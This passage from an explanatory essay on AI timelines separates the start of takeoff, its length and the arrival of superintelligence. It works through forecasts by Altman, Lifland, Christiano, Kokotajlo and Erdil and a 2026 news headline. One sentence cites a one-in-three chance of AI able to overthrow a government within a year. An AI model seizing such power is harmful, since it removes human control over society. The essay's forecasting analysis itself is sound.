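In February 2026 Altman told an audience in New Delhi that AGI felt "pretty close at this point". Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world “not prepared” as AGI feels close* (2026) reports that he described the trajectory inside the leading labs as faster and more disruptive than he had expected. This could mean an earlier takeoff, a shorter one, or both.

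Other statements from that period mostly concern dates or recent progress. Outlook Business' *By 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity could reside in data centres* takes its title from a forecast in his speech at the India AI Impact Summit. As evidence of speed, he said that AI had gone from struggling with high-school mathematics to doing research-level mathematics. TechCentral.ie reports that OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That date could mark the start of a takeoff, but none of these statements gives the takeoff's length.

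If we take literally his statement from 2025 that takeoff had already started, T1 is in the past and can't come any sooner. "Faster" must then mean a shorter takeoff. If takeoff starts with AGI, which he still placed in the future, he may only have meant that AGI was coming sooner. In the numerical example, either reading could bring superintelligence forward by a year:

Earlier start: T1 = 9, D = 2, T2 = 11

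Shorter takeoff: T1 = 10, D = 1, T2 = 11

His conclusion that the world isn't prepared gets stronger in both cases. But they have different implications for his old argument that an early AGI with a slow takeoff is safest, because in 2023 he wanted an earlier start and hoped it would prevent a shorter takeoff.

### Questions to ask about a claim

A reader can sort out most such claims by asking:

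- Which milestone does the date refer to?
- Is the date a median, a most likely year or an early possibility?
- When does takeoff start, and how long would it then last?
- What does the forecast assume that people will do?
- What changed the forecast, and does it affect progress before takeoff, during it or both?

On 19 November 2026, the US government technology site Nextgov published the story *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026). In the rest of the headline, experts say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year.

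The headline is about superintelligence, the end of takeoff, but that month's best-known forecast was mainly about earlier milestones. Lifland and colleagues expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Mowshowitz calls both of these systems "superintelligence", so by his usage the headline could come true with an AI that only automates AI research. He also lists six things that people count down to when they talk about timelines, from a system with particular abilities to everyone's death.

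"May" and "as soon as" mark the date as an early possibility, but they fit almost any probability. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. In a debate that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Kokotajlo put the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 above 50%. His opponent, the researcher Ege Erdil, put it at about 20%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. He takes a much earlier date seriously, but a reader who took "as soon as" for his best guess would be wrong by more than a decade.

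The headline gives no start date for takeoff. If takeoff began when progress at Anthropic sped up, which METR dates to October 2025, superintelligence by the end of 2027 would mean a takeoff of at most about 26 months. If it begins with a superhuman AI researcher sometime in 2027, meeting the same deadline would require a takeoff of less than a year. Two readers could accept the headline's date and still disagree about how much of takeoff is left.

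Christiano assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down, and so do Lifland and colleagues. Without that condition, their forecasts sound like a schedule that people can't change. The assumption also matters when comparing older forecasts, because until August 2026 the AI Futures Project hadn't settled whether its dates allowed for deliberate slowdowns. The group admitted in its summer update that the supporting documents implied they did, while some of the forecasters had assumed they didn't.

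According to the subheading of Croxton's story, the cause is AI speeding up research, potentially in a runaway loop. If takeoff has already started, this can only shorten what remains of it, and every month cut from D is also cut from T2. The size of the cut depends on which parts of research AI can speed up. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) adapted the AI Futures Project's model to separate two kinds of research judgement. The first is judging which small experiments will still work at a larger scale, which is fairly easy to test. The second is judging whether success on a company's own measures leads to anything valuable in the real world, which is much harder to test. If AI improves equally quickly at both, the model predicts AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks in June 2027. If AI improves only a sixth as quickly at the second, the predicted date is February 2029.

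These two dates are 20 months apart even though both versions start from the same acceleration at Anthropic. The evidence behind the headline is therefore a reason to take 2027 seriously, but it doesn't show that superintelligence will arrive then. Mowshowitz sensibly concludes that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, and also bad if it fails when the crucial events come later.
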